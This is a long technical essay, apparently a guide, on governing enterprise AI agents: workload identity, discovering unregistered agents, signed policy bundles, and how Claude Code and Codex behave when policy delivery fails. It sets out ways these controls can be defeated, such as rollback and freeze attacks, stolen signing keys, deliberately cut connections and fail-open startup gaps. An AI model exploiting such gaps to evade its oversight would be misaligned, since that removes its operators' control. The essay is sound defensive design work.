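A service needs to check two separate identities, that of the agent's software and that of the person it works for, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online sign-in. Companies often establish the software's identity with a workload identity, a verifiable name for a running program. The platform that starts the program can supply this name, so nobody has to store a long-lived password inside the agent.

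Attestation can strengthen this identity by providing signed evidence about a machine or the software on it, preferably backed by a key that cannot leave the hardware. Apple's macOS 27 offers both hardware-bound keys and device attestation to managed apps. For an agent, suitable attestation could show that an approved enforcer is running on a company machine, but not that the agent's instructions are sensible or that it has no other route to its tools.

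The company also needs a registry, a central list of its agents and their owners. South recommends managing agents with the systems that companies already use for staff accounts, including SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many services. When an employee leaves, the company can then close the employee's accounts and those of their agents together.

In the example company, enrolment might go like this:

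1. An employee registers an agent's purpose, tools, department and end date, and a manager approves the entry.
2. When the agent starts, its host machine also starts an enforcer under a separate account and sends attestation evidence to the company's identity service.
3. The service issues an identity for this run only, valid for ten minutes. The enforcer keeps the private key where the agent cannot read it.
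4. The enforcer loads the current policy bundle and data labels, and only then allows the first tool call.
5. The enforcer renews the identity every ten minutes and reports its bundle version each time. If the agent starts a helper, the helper gets its own identity, and the registry records its parent.

With 2,000 agents, the identity service would handle a little over three renewals a second. Somebody who copied the agent to a home computer would not have the key or the attestation evidence. A copy on a company machine would get its own identity, so the registry could count copies correctly.

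The manager's approval guards against a problem South describes with the Model Context Protocol. The protocol made connections easy by using dynamic client registration, which lets any program register with a server and obtain credentials. An open registration address therefore produces large numbers of anonymous clients that have valid credentials but nobody responsible for them.

South also objects to agents using their owner's account, because no one can then tell from the logs whether the person or the agent acted. The paper recommends "on-behalf-of" credentials that identify both. It also warns that each vendor may build its own identity system for agents. A company using five vendors would then have to keep five registries consistent and revoke a rogue agent's access in the right one.

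### Finding the agents nobody registered

Staff will install agents without asking. When Microsoft (2026) released its agent-management product, Agent 365, in May, it described employees installing tools such as Claude Code and OpenClaw outside company controls, which it called "shadow AI". OpenClaw is an agent that runs on a user's own computer. The first controls were narrow. Thurrott's *Microsoft Agent 365 Platform Goes Out of Preview* reported that Intune could block common ways of running OpenClaw on managed Windows PCs, and that blocking for other agents would follow.

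According to Microsoft, its security software, Defender, now looks for a longer list of 23 command-line tools, desktop apps, code editors, editor extensions and OpenClaw-like agents on Windows machines. For some, it also finds the configured Model Context Protocol servers. This gives an administrator an idea of what those agents can reach and which to check first, for example one connected to the payroll system before one connected to a calendar.

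Microsoft has since added ways to control the agents it finds. Cloud Wars reports that Defender can block malicious instructions aimed at several of these agents, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, and that administrators can require local agents to run inside a hardened Windows container. Unlike an inventory alone, the container gives the company a known place to put an enforcer.

In October, the device management company Fleet added an inventory for Mac, Windows and Linux. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Fleet launches AI governance tools for employee devices* that administrators can use it to list agents, plugins and Model Context Protocol servers by publisher, version and device, and that it is part of Fleet's free product. Another feature shows what staff send to AI tools and what comes back. This may help catch leaks of customer data, but it is far more intrusive than a list of installed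 programs, and a company can find unregistered agents without it.

Inventories of this kind work best on known products and managed machines. They may miss a short script that an employee wrote to call a model directly, and they cannot inspect a personal laptop or an agent on a vendor's servers. The company can look for such agents in bills from model providers, network records and the access logs of its own databases. An auditor should compare all of these sources with the registry in both directions, because an agent that appears only in the registry may have stopped running or lost its enforcer.

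The hardest agent to find is one that works through an employee's own browser session. South notes that agents controlling a screen bypass the usual authorisation controls on programs, and such an agent looks to the payroll system like an authorised person on a compliant laptop. Device checks do not help much because they assess the laptop rather than the agent. Anthropic documents a sign-in method for its desktop app that can satisfy Conditional Access device policies, which is convenient for staff but does not show which rules the agent is following. The payroll system could require a fingerprint or physical security key for each change to bank details, so that an agent could not complete the change without a person present.

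## Packaging and signing the rules

A newly enrolled enforcer receives policy bundles over a network and stores them on disk, and an attacker may be able to alter them in either place. Before loading a bundle, the enforcer must confirm that it comes from a trusted publisher, that every file is present and unaltered, that the publisher is allowed to make rules of that kind, and that no newer version has replaced it. A signature helps only with the first two checks. Microsoft has proposed a detailed design for all four, but an older specification for software updates has a better way to detect outdated rules.

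In April, Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit, free software that checks agents' actions against rules. The toolkit loaded any rule file it could parse, signed or not, so anyone able to write to the right folder could change the rules for every agent. Microsoft's *ADR 0029* (2026), a design record dated 29 May, proposes signed bundles to prevent this. In June, Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* still listed the proposal as under review. The toolkit was a public preview in September, according to *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes a new policy layer for version 5.0 whose details may still change. The signing design is therefore best read as a careful plan that has no record of use.

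### What a bundle contains

Under the proposal, a bundle is a single archive holding a licence, one or more rule files and a manifest. The manifest lists the publisher's identity, the bundle's name, version and creation time, and a SHA-256 hash of every file. A hash is a short value computed from a file's exact bytes. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

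The publisher signs only the manifest, using a signature scheme called Ed25519. Since the manifest contains the file hashes, one signature protects the whole bundle:

- file hash = SHA-256(the file's bytes)
- content hash = SHA-256(the manifest in a fixed form)
- signature = Ed25519(private key, the manifest in a fixed form)

Two programs can write the same data with different spacing or in a different order, which changes the hash. The fixed form prevents this, so the content hash identifies the bundle exactly. A version number is not enough because a dishonest publisher could put the same number on two different bundles.

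A bundle can require other bundles, but only by their exact content hashes, so a publisher cannot ask for "version 3 or later". Every machine that loads the bundle therefore gets identical rules. The drawback is that if ten bundles require a shared one and its publisher corrects an error, all ten need new versions before they can use the correction.

### The trust root and the lockfile

Each deployment keeps a trust root, a file listing the publishers whose bundles its enforcers accept. The file starts empty, so an enforcer accepts nothing until an operator adds a publisher. Each publisher's entry contains fingerprints of its public keys, the lowest bundle version an enforcer may load, and the kinds of rules the publisher may supply. Microsoft distinguishes six kinds: prohibitions, permissions, outbound network traffic, spending limits, content filters and requirements for human approval.

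The manifest lists the kinds of rule in a bundle, but the enforcer determines the kinds by parsing the rules instead of relying on that list. If the company allows a supplier to provide only content filters, the enforcer rejects any bundle from that supplier that also contains a spending limit. By default, it also rejects any bundle with a section it does not recognise, since that section could contain a rule of a forbidden kind.

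The lockfile, a second local file, records exactly which bundles the deployment uses. An address such as "payroll-rules:42" could later point to a different bundle, so the installer resolves it once and writes the bundle's content hash to the lockfile. The enforcer then loads only a bundle with that hash.

Neither file has built-in protection against tampering. The trust root is unsigned, so an attacker who can edit it can add a publisher and a key. Microsoft relies on operating-system permissions or the company's configuration tools to prevent this, and has the enforcer log the file's hash and modification time at every start. Microsoft lists signing the trust root as future work. Until then, the separate enforcer account recommended earlier also has to protect these files from the agent.

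### One bundle through the checks

Version 42 of the example company's rules bans agents from writing to the payroll database. Microsoft's procedure for loading it has 17 steps, which come down to these:

1. The enforcer obtains the archive and scans it before writing anything to disk. It rejects unlisted or duplicate files, links, paths that lead outside the bundle, and, by default, archives over 10 MiB.
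2. It computes the content hash and looks for the publisher in the trust root.
3. It checks the operator's own list of revoked bundles and keys.
4. It gets the publisher's keys, verifies the signature, and confirms that the trust root lists the signing key.
5. It hashes each file and compares the result with the manifest.
6. It works out the kinds of rules in the bundle and compares them with the publisher's limits. It also checks the version against the minimum and the bundle's age against a maximum, which is 365 days by default.
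7. It confirms that the bundle appears in a transparency log and that no revocation has followed it.
8. It compares the content hash with the lockfile and puts any required bundles through the same procedure.
9. It combines the rules, records the load in an audit log, and begins to apply them.

If any step fails, the enforcer loads nothing from the bundle. The company can run the same code when it builds an agent to find a missing signature or lockfile entry before the agent reaches production.

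The transparency log in step 7 is a public list that its operator can add to but not edit. The sample trust root uses Rekor, a log run by the software-signing project Sigstore. Auditors can check that nobody has removed or changed an entry, and a publisher can watch for signatures made in its name. The main benefit is that anyone who signs a bundle with a stolen key has to publish evidence of the theft before any enforcer will load the bundle.

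An enforcer can confirm that a bundle is in the log without having the whole log. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains, and signs that value. Anyone with an entry and the neighbouring hash at each level can recompute the final value. For a log of about 19 million entries, roughly the size implied by Microsoft's sample lockfile, this takes at most 25 hashes, because 2^25 is about 34 million. The lockfile stores the proof, so the enforcer can check it without a network connection.

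### What each check stops

Suppose an attacker changes "deny" to "allow" in the payroll rule on an enforcer's disk. The file no longer matches its hash in the manifest, so step 5 fails. If the attacker also updates the hash to match, the manifest no longer matches its signature, and step 4 fails.

An attacker could instead sign a new bundle with their own key. The bundle fails step 2 if it is signed under an unfamiliar name. If it is signed under the security department's name, it fails step 4 because the trust root does not list the attacker's key.

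Replacing version 42 with version 41 is harder to detect, because version 41 has correct hashes and a correct signature. The lockfile stops the replacement if it already contains the hash of version 42, and the minimum version stops it if an operator has raised that minimum to 42. Both protections work only if someone has updated a file on that machine. An enforcer with Monday's lockfile and trust root will load version 41 on Wednesday, because no check compares a bundle with the versions the enforcer loaded before.

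A stolen signing key is the most serious case. Microsoft requires the log, or the installer that uses it, to reject a second bundle with the same publisher, name and version. This stops a thief from issuing an altered version 42, but the thief can still sign a version 43 that omits the payroll ban and passes every authenticity check. The publisher's limits do not prevent this, because the enforcer checks the kinds of rules a bundle contains and so does not detect a missing prohibition.

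Enforcers would still not load version 43 until somebody installed it and updated the lockfile. If a person reviews each update, they may notice the missing ban. If the company installs new versions automatically, the log may reveal the theft, but probably only after the enforcers have loaded the bundle. An operator can then revoke the key with one line in the trust root. This blocks everything signed with that key, including the genuine version 42, so the publisher must re-sign the good rules with a new key.

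### How The Update Framework divides the signing

An attacker with one stolen key could not forge a policy bundle if each bundle needed two signatures. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure software updates, can require multiple signatures. Its development began in 2009, after two researchers found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF works with any type of file, so a company can use it for policy bundles as well as programs. Sigstore, a software-signing project, uses it to distribute the public keys of its log.

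TUF divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys. The Update Framework's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends the expiry times below.

| Role | What it signs | Where its keys should be | Recommended expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of trusted keys for all the roles | Offline | 1 year |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the files to deliver | Offline | 1 year |
| Snapshot | The current version of every targets file | Online or offline | 1 day |
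| Timestamp | The hash and version of the latest snapshot | Online | 1 day |

Each role can have a threshold, the number of different keys that must sign a file before the client (here, the enforcer) accepts it. The example company could give targets keys to three members of its security staff and require two signatures. If each key had a 1% chance of theft in a year and the thefts were independent, the chance of thieves getting at least two would be about 0.03%. Keeping all three keys on one server would remove most of that advantage.

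A client starts each update with the root file. To replace keys, the root role issues a new version of the file, which must be signed by enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. A client that has been offline downloads every version it missed, in order, and checks each against the one before. This lets it move from a key it trusted two years ago to today's key without anyone visiting the machine.

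The client then downloads the timestamp file and uses it to find the right snapshot, then the targets file and finally the bundle. The timestamp file is tiny, so clients can fetch it often. At each stage the client checks the signatures and the expiry date, and confirms that the version is no lower than the one it has stored. This procedure is the basis of TUF's defenses against three attacks that use only genuine, correctly signed files.

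In a rollback attack, the attacker offers version 41 to a client that has already accepted version 42. The client stores the higher number and rejects the older file, so an operator doesn't have to raise the minimum version. A newly installed client has no stored number and has to rely on the expiry dates.

In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps showing the client the same files so that it never learns of version 42. The files are genuine, but the timestamp expires within a day and the attacker cannot produce a new one. The client then detects that something is wrong, as long as its clock is correct. It still cannot get the new rules, and whoever uses TUF must decide whether the client should stop or carry on.

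A mix-and-match attack combines files that were never current at the same time. Suppose the company renames the database label "payroll" to "restricted pay" on Tuesday and publishes new rules and new labels together. An enforcer with Tuesday's rules and Monday's labels would find no database labeled "restricted pay" and fail to apply the ban. TUF's snapshot prevents this by listing the versions that belong together. Microsoft's lockfile does much the same by recording every bundle's hash, provided the company puts the labels in a bundle too.

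The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it has to stay online for an automated process that signs with it every day. A thief who has only this key cannot create or change rules, but can keep clients on the current version by signing new timestamps for an old snapshot until that snapshot expires. With the recommended settings, it expires within a day. Red Hat's product manual *Updating The Update Framework metadata files* gives example settings in which timestamps last 10 days and snapshots last 26 weeks. An auditor should therefore check a TUF system's expiry settings before relying on it for freshness.

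TUF has weaker control over what each publisher may do. It can restrict a publisher to files with certain names, but it does not examine their contents, so it cannot reject a spending limit inside a content-filter bundle. A company can have both protections by delivering Microsoft's bundles through TUF.

### A year or a day

Microsoft accepts a bundle of signed rules for 365 days by default, and TUF recommends that the targets file expire after a year. But a TUF client also needs a new signed statement each day confirming that those rules are still the latest. Microsoft's enforcer does not, so if nothing on the machine changes, it can keep loading Monday's version 41 for a year after the company banned payroll writes.

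An operator could reduce the maximum age to one day, but the publisher would then have to issue a new bundle every day even if no rule had changed. Each new creation time would change the manifest and its hash, requiring a new version number and a new entry in every lockfile. The publisher would also be tempted to keep its main signing key online. TUF avoids this by using a separate, less powerful key to renew a very small file.

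The transparency log does not provide daily confirmation either. A stored proof shows that version 41 was in the log when the log's operator signed that state. If the publisher posts a revocation on Tuesday, a proof from Monday still verifies but does not show the revocation. Step 7 of Microsoft's procedure is a search for later revocations. But according to the design record, routine loads can run entirely on stored proofs, and an enforcer must contact something outside the machine to find a new revocation.

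Searching the log is also harder than the design assumes. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* says the new version cannot look up an entry by its hash and no longer has a search index, though a separate search service is planned. Sigstore advises users to keep the proof they receive at upload. In 2026, Sigstore decided to keep the older version as the default for the foreseeable future, so Microsoft's lookup may work for now. But the old search index was only a best-effort service, so a missing result would not reliably show that no revocation existed. A company that depends on revocations should run a central monitor that reads every new log entry and sends its enforcers a list of revoked bundles.

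Microsoft's design allows for such a list in the trust root. An operator can add a bundle's content hash or a key's fingerprint without the publisher's cooperation, which is useful when the publisher is slow or its key has been stolen. But the enforcer checks the list only when it loads a bundle, so an enforcer that already has version 41 in memory keeps applying it until something triggers another check.

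Microsoft recommends running the checks on a schedule for this reason, and lets a deployment raise an alarm or isolate itself if they fail. How well this works depends on what the machine has received. Suppose that the company revokes version 41 at 10:00 on Tuesday and that every enforcer repeats its checks every five minutes:

- On a connected machine that received the new trust root at 10:01, the next check finds version 41 on the revocation list. The enforcer stops using it by 10:06.
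- On a machine where somebody has edited the rules by hand, the next check finds that the file no longer matches its hash.
- On the machine that lost its connection on Monday, the check passes. The bundle, trust root and lockfile are all the same as before, so the enforcer gets the same result every five minutes until version 41 is a year old.

Periodic checks are good at detecting tampering and applying revocations that have arrived, but they cannot detect a revocation that has failed to arrive. For that, the check needs an input that expires unless the centre renews it, such as a TUF timestamp. The recommended one-day expiry suits software updates but would be far too long for an emergency ban on payroll writes, so the company might choose ten minutes. An automated process can easily sign six small files an hour, but with a shorter expiry, a brief failure at the centre affects every enforcer.

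Microsoft's *ADR 0008* (2026), a separate proposal for agents that call another organisation's tools, has the tool check whether the agent's copy of the policy is recent enough. The tool's owner publishes the lowest policy version it will accept. When the owner adds a restriction, it raises that number, and the tool refuses any agent with an older copy until the agent fetches the new one. When the owner relaxes a rule, the agent can keep using its old copy until it expires, after five minutes by default. Work already in progress may finish under the old rules.

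Within one company, the payroll database could use this method instead of the five-minute credentials described earlier, and refuse any write that an enforcer had approved under version 41. The method protects only tools that check the version, so the disconnected agent could still delete files on its own machine. Microsoft keeps the two proposals separate, so a company that adopted the signed bundles would have to add the version check itself.

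### Combining rules from several publishers

A company may load rules from its security department, from individual teams and from an outside specialist in compliance. Microsoft's design applies the deny-overrides method across all their bundles. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the actions that three bundles permit, and D₁, D₂ and D₃ are the actions they prohibit, then

allowed = (A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ A₃) − (D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ D₃)

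An action is therefore allowed only if at least one bundle permits it and none prohibits it. Adding a bundle can never remove a prohibition, whatever priority the publisher gives the new bundle's rules.

For example, the security department prohibits agents from emailing salary data outside the company. The payroll team permits its agent to email each employee's payslip to the address on file, and a compliance firm permits agents to send reports to the company's auditor. The payroll agent can therefore send payslips to company addresses but not to private ones, and agents can send the auditor only reports that contain no salary data. If the payroll team or the compliance firm tried to cancel the prohibition in its own bundle, the enforcer would reject the entire set of rules.

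Microsoft already applies a milder version within a single organisation. Its *ADR 0014* (2026), a design record accepted in April, covers teams that refine company-wide rules. In a three-layer example in Microsoft's *Tutorial 35*, the security chief bans the export of personal data. When a customer-service team writes a rule with the same name that permits exports, the toolkit ignores that rule, logs a warning and loads the others. This is more convenient than rejecting everything, but a team that does not read its logs may believe it has an exception.

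This arrangement lets a security chief ban an action once and know, without reading every other publisher's bundle, that none of them permits it. It also limits the damage from a stolen key, since a thief with the payroll team's key cannot remove the security department's prohibitions.

The drawback is that a mistaken prohibition also binds everyone. Suppose the compliance firm wants to stop agents from emailing US social security numbers and prohibits any message containing a nine-digit number. The company's invoice numbers also have nine digits, so none of its 2,000 agents can send an invoice, and the sales team cannot make an exception. Microsoft deliberately accepts this loss of flexibility and lets only whoever set a prohibition grant exceptions to it.

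The firm could take days to publish a correction. The company could remove the firm's bundle from its lockfile, but that would also remove the firm's useful prohibitions. Revoking the bundle while the lockfile still requires it would be worse, because the enforcers would fail to load their rules. The risk also grows with the number of publishers. If each of ten publishers had a 2% chance of issuing an overly broad prohibition in a given month, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

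The software company GitLab uses the opposite order, according to its *Agent tool governance*. It applies the most specific rule first, so a project's setting comes before its group's. A sales team could then fix the invoice problem for itself within minutes, but it could also relax a prohibition that was correct. I'd choose Microsoft's order for banning payroll writes and GitLab's for a preference such as which search tool agents should use.

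A company can keep Microsoft's order and still reduce the risk by letting only a few publishers issue prohibitions and by trying each new bundle on a few agents before releasing it to the rest. The sample trust root does not let an outside community publisher add prohibitions, but it does let that publisher add permissions. Where the enforcer blocks anything that no rule permits, an outsider's permission can allow an action that the company never thought to prohibit. A company that relies on blocking by default should therefore deny outside publishers both powers, or first write explicit prohibitions for the actions it most wants to prevent.

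## Delivering the rules and deciding what happens when delivery fails

A signed bundle has no effect until it reaches the enforcers. A company can deliver it in several ways, but all of them sometimes fail, so the designer has to decide in advance what an agent may do when its enforcer has old rules, damaged rules or none. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, handle these failures differently, but both carry on in some cases where an administrator might expect them to stop.

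### Polling, push, open connections and software images

With polling, each enforcer requests new rules from the centre on a schedule. This is the simplest method, because the centre needs no list of addresses and an enforcer whose request fails can try again at the next poll. More frequent polling shortens the delay but increases the load. If the example company's 2,000 enforcers poll once an hour, the centre handles about one request every two seconds, but a new ban takes 30 minutes on average to reach an enforcer. Polling every ten seconds reduces the average to five seconds and raises the load to 200 requests a second.

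Most of those requests return nothing new, so checking a small file like TUF's timestamp first saves a lot of traffic. At one poll a minute, fetching a 1-megabyte bundle every time would move about 2.9 terabytes a day across the fleet, compared with about 2.9 gigabytes for a 1-kilobyte file.

With push, the centre sends a message as soon as the rules change, which can cut the delay to seconds. But the centre needs a current address for every enforcer, and company firewalls often block incoming messages. Messages can also get lost, so push needs scheduled polling as a backup, as in device management.

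A long-lived connection avoids the firewall problem because the enforcer opens it and leaves it open for the centre to use. The centre can also send a short "heartbeat" at regular intervals. If heartbeats normally arrive every 30 seconds and none has arrived for 90, the enforcer can treat contact as lost, whereas an enforcer that polls hourly might not detect the failure for an hour. The example fleet would need 2,000 open connections and about 67 heartbeats a second. When the centre restarts, all 2,000 enforcers try to reconnect at once and may overload it, so each should first wait a random time of up to about a minute.

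The company can also put the rules in the software image, the set of programs and files from which a container or virtual machine starts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reads a settings file in the image when a company hosts its sessions on its own servers. An agent started this way has its rules before its first action and needs no network to get them. But changing a rule means rebuilding the image and restarting every agent. An agent that runs ten-minute jobs gets the new rules at its next job, while one that runs for a month may keep the old rules until somebody restarts it. The image is therefore a good place for a strict baseline that seldom changes, and the company can deliver all other rules by polling or an open connection.

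### Four cases to settle in advance

Whichever method a company uses, its enforcers will meet these four situations:

- First start with no cache. The enforcer has no rules from the centre. This happens once or twice in the life of a laptop, but at every start for an agent in a container that the company deletes after each job.
- Start with a cache. The enforcer has rules from an earlier run. It can apply them at once and look for newer ones in the background, or make the agent wait.
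- Loss of contact during a session. The agent is in the middle of its work, and stopping it may leave a job half done, such as a payment sent but not recorded.
- An invalid payload. New rules arrive, but the enforcer cannot read some or all of them.

An invalid payload needs different treatment from the other cases because it tends to affect the whole fleet. A network fault may disconnect one office, but a working delivery system sends a policy with a misplaced comma to every enforcer. If the enforcers respond by stopping their agents, a typo stops the company's work. If they keep their previous rules, the agents continue without the new ban that the administrator thinks is in force.

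### Claude Code

An organisation can write rules for Claude Code in a web console. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* explains that Claude Code fetches these rules at startup and checks for updates every hour while a session is open. With a few exceptions, the rules override the developer's own settings.

If a machine has no cached rules, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the rules when a developer signs in at startup, and applies them from the first screen if they arrive in time. If they don't, or if the developer doesn't sign in at startup, the session opens while the fetch continues, and runs without the restrictions for what Anthropic calls "a brief window". If the fetch fails, the session continues without the console's rules, but any rules the company has installed on the device still apply.

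These defaults suit a developer at a keyboard better than an unattended agent. An agent that starts with a stored key never signs in, so it does not get the five-second wait. The warning about a failed fetch appears only in interactive sessions, so people may not notice that the agent has no rules from the console.

If a machine has cached rules, Claude Code applies them immediately and fetches newer ones in the background. The cached rules stay in force until a fetch succeeds, so a machine whose fetches keep failing can apply the same old rules indefinitely.

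Claude Code holds back cached settings that affect its connection to the server, such as proxy addresses, certificates and credentials, until the server confirms them. If they applied at once, a bad proxy address in the cache could redirect or intercept the request that would replace it. Any policy system that can change its own network settings needs a similar precaution, because one mistaken bundle could otherwise stop the enforcers from receiving the correction.

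If an hourly refresh fails during a session, the agent continues under the rules it already has. When a refresh succeeds, most changes take effect without a restart. Some, such as a change of model, take effect only at the next launch, and a few kinds need the developer's approval. Anthropic warns that a session left open for weeks can lag behind a rollout. Administrators can set a minimum program version, which prevents an outdated copy from starting but does not end a session that is already running.

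For organisations that find the startup gaps unacceptable, Anthropic provides a setting called `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`. With it, Claude Code will not open a session until it has fetched fresh rules, and it exits if the fetch fails. Claude Code also caches the setting, so the same check applies to later starts. A company can cover the first start on a new machine by installing the setting through device management.

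The sign-in commands still work in this mode. Otherwise, a developer whose login had expired would need the rules to sign in again but could not fetch them without signing in. The request for new rules also includes an instruction for proxies not to return a stored copy, because an ordinary company proxy could otherwise accidentally keep the fleet on outdated rules.

The strict setting does not change the hourly refresh. An agent that starts properly at 9:00 and loses its connection at 9:05 can work for the rest of the day on its 9:00 rules. Anthropic also offers the Claude apps gateway, a server that companies run themselves to deliver these settings, to customers who use its models through cloud providers such as Amazon Bedrock. Claude Code at these companies exits by default if it cannot reach the gateway at startup, but its background refresh also fails open. An auditor who learns that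 a company's Claude Code "fails closed" should ask whether that applies only at startup.

If part of a new payload is invalid, Claude Code reports an error, drops the invalid entries and applies the rest, substituting stricter values for some of the dropped settings. If it can't salvage anything, it keeps the last rules it accepted, or exits if the strict setting is on. Microsoft's bundle design, by contrast, rejects the whole bundle if one check fails. Claude Code's approach keeps a small error from discarding fifty good rules, but if the error is in the new payroll ban, the ban may not load even though the other rules do. Anthropic advises administrators to check a change on a test machine first with `claude doctor`. On any machine, this command also shows whether the last fetch worked and, if it failed, why.

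### Why Anthropic recommends device management

Anthropic describes its server-delivered settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". The program that applies them runs on the developer's machine, and a user can bypass them without administrator rights if the device is unmanaged. The settings help a company give cooperative staff the same rules, but an auditor should not count them as protection against an insider.

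For stronger assurance, Anthropic recommends delivering the settings through device management where a company has it, because the operating system can then prevent users from changing them. This adds a second delay because Claude Code checks those settings every 30 minutes. A ban that takes Intune 50 minutes to deliver to a laptop may therefore take 80 minutes to reach the agent. If the company installs the rules as a file in a protected system folder, Claude Code reloads them when the file changes.

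Many companies will need both routes, because device settings do not reach sessions in Anthropic's cloud. Anthropic also states that sessions in Cowork, a feature of its desktop app, never fetch rules from the web console, so a company has to use device settings to deliver rules to Cowork sessions that run on the user's machine.

Administrators who use both routes can accidentally disable most of their device rules. By default, Claude Code takes nearly all its rules from the highest-ranked source that provides any, and the console ranks above device management. If the example company had forty prohibitions in its device settings and somebody later set one harmless preference in the console, most of the forty would stop applying on every machine that fetched the preference. Claude Code shows no warning about the skipped source, although its `/status` command lists it. Since version 2.1.242,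 administrators can choose to merge the sources instead, and the strictest value then applies for settings that act as locks.

### Codex

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. Requirements can come from OpenAI's cloud service, from device management on a Mac, or from a system file, in that order of precedence. Codex combines them field by field, so a lower source fills in whatever the higher ones leave unset. Adding one unrelated setting in the cloud would therefore leave forty prohibitions on the device in force, whereas Claude Code's default would drop them.

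*Codex CLI v0.137.0 Stable* (2026) describes a release of 4 June that delivers cloud requirements and defaults in one bundle, which Codex fetches at sign-in. In its example, a university could let students choose between two approval settings but not turn approvals off, and could block network access regardless of what their local files contain.

At startup, Codex first looks for cached requirements. It uses them only if they have not expired, their signature is valid, and they belong to the signed-in user. Otherwise it fetches new ones. In Codex's published code from March 2026, the cache lasted 30 minutes and a background task refreshed it every five minutes. Codex tried each fetch up to five times and gave up after 15 seconds in total. The signature was meant to catch casual tampering, not to stop a determined user, so it gives less assurance than the publishers' signatures on policy bundles.

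OpenAI's documentation does not match its code on what happens when the fetch fails and there is no valid cache. As of June, OpenAI described the process as "best-effort" and stated that Codex "continues without the managed requirements layer". But OpenAI's engineers had changed the command-line program to fail closed in February, and by March it would not load a configuration for Business and Enterprise accounts without the cloud requirements. The first version, in January, had failed open, and its list of later work included a switch to failing closed, so the documentation may describe the older behaviour.

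User reports from August also suggest that at least one feature fails closed. In *Codex Browser blocked on Personal Pro*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, users describe losing browser control because an "admin-enforced policy could not be verified". The title refers to a personal plan, which would normally have no administrator. Users reported similar failures on Windows, macOS and Linux, but nobody had confirmed the cause.

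OpenAI reworked the delivery system in May and June, so the March code does not show how today's version behaves either. Failing closed seems more likely for company accounts, but an auditor should record the question as unresolved until the company has tested the version it runs.

A Codex session keeps the rules it started with. In *Add cloud-managed config layer support*, an OpenAI engineer, joeflorencio-openai (2026), described cloud configuration at the end of May as "pull-based and snapshot-oriented", without dynamic reloading. OpenAI tells administrators that saved changes "apply immediately for matching users", but the cache and the snapshot can both delay them. For example, suppose Codex caches its rules for 30 minutes at 9:40, the developer closes it, and an administrator publishes a ban at 9:45. A session opened at 10:05 starts under the 9:40 rules and keeps them until it ends,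 even if the background task has fetched the ban by 10:10.

An invalid payload would have had a delayed effect under the March code. If an administrator published an unreadable file at 10:00 and the service did not catch the error, the background refresh would fail but existing caches would remain usable until they expired. Unless the administrator corrected the file, all of them would expire by 10:30, and no one on an affected account could start a new session. An empty file would have been more dangerous, because Codex read it as a valid policy with no requirements. A policy format should have an explicit way to state "no rules", so that an enforcer can reject a blank reply as an error.

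The table compares the defaults for rules that the two companies' services deliver. It leaves out Claude Code's gateway.

| Case | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First start, no cache | Waits up to five seconds at sign-in, otherwise starts while fetching. Continues without server rules if the fetch fails. | Tries several times. If all attempts fail, continues without cloud rules (June documentation) or refuses to start (March code). |
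| Start with a cache | Applies it at once, whatever its age, and fetches in the background. | Applies it if it is valid and unexpired. Otherwise, as for a first start. |
| Contact lost during a session | Continues on the current rules and tries again hourly. | Continues on the rules loaded at the start. |
| Invalid payload | Drops invalid entries and applies the rest. Keeps the last accepted rules if nothing is usable. | Uses any valid cache. After that, refuses to start (March code). |
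| Optional stricter behaviour | Exits at startup unless it can fetch fresh, usable rules. | None documented. |

Neither product stops a running agent when it loses contact with the centre. That is reasonable when a developer is watching the screen. For an unattended agent with access to payroll, the company would need another control that expires, such as the short-lived database credentials described earlier.

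### Weighing a wrong action against a stopped fleet

A company can choose between failing open and failing closed by comparing two costs. Let p be the chance that, during an outage, an agent does something that the current rules forbid but its cached rules allow. Let H be the harm if it does, and S the cost of stopping the agent until contact returns. Failing closed is the cheaper choice when

p × H > S

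Stopping an agent during a one-hour outage might cost $100 in delayed work. If a payroll agent could send a $5,000 salary to a thief, failing closed is worthwhile once p exceeds 2%. If a coding agent's worst likely mistake would cost $50 of somebody's time to undo, failing open is better even if the mistake is certain. The two agents differ mainly in whether the company can reverse their actions, so a designer can often choose correctly for each tool without estimating p.

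Estimating p only from how often the rules change and how often the network fails would be a mistake, because it treats the two events as independent. An attacker who can interrupt the connection will do so just when the company publishes a ban that the attacker wants to keep from the agents. For payments and other likely targets, the designer should assume that an outage may be deliberate. But if the agents fail closed, an attacker can stop them by cutting the connection, so a company that fears sabotage more than theft may reasonably prefer to let them continue.

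The harm from stopping also grows faster than the number of agents that stop. If one agent stops, another can do its work for an hour, but a central failure stops all 2,000 at once and leaves none to cover. Some agents, such as one that blocks fraudulent card payments, prevent harm by running. Stopping that agent because its rules are an hour old would probably do more damage than letting it continue.

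Running on old rules is much safer than running on none, because yesterday's bundle usually contains nearly all of today's prohibitions. Stopping an agent that has no bundle also leaves nothing half finished, since it has not started work. The sensible default for unattended agents is therefore to refuse to start without rules but to accept cached rules for a limited time. Claude Code's ordinary settings let an agent continue in both cases, and its strict setting forbids both at startup. A limit on the cache's age, such as Codex has, would give administrators an option between the two.

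### Degraded operation

An enforcer that loses contact can restrict the agent to safer actions until contact returns. This is called a degraded mode, a middle option between allowing everything the old rules permit and blocking everything.

Snowflake's *Managed settings* explains that if the policy file for CoCo Desktop, the data company's desktop agent, is malformed or unreadable, the app enters a restricted mode, in which it denies actions by default and shows a banner. The banner lets staff report the problem instead of wondering why the agent keeps refusing. One bad file can still disrupt every machine that receives it. An enforcer that already has a valid older bundle could apply that bundle and the restrictions together.

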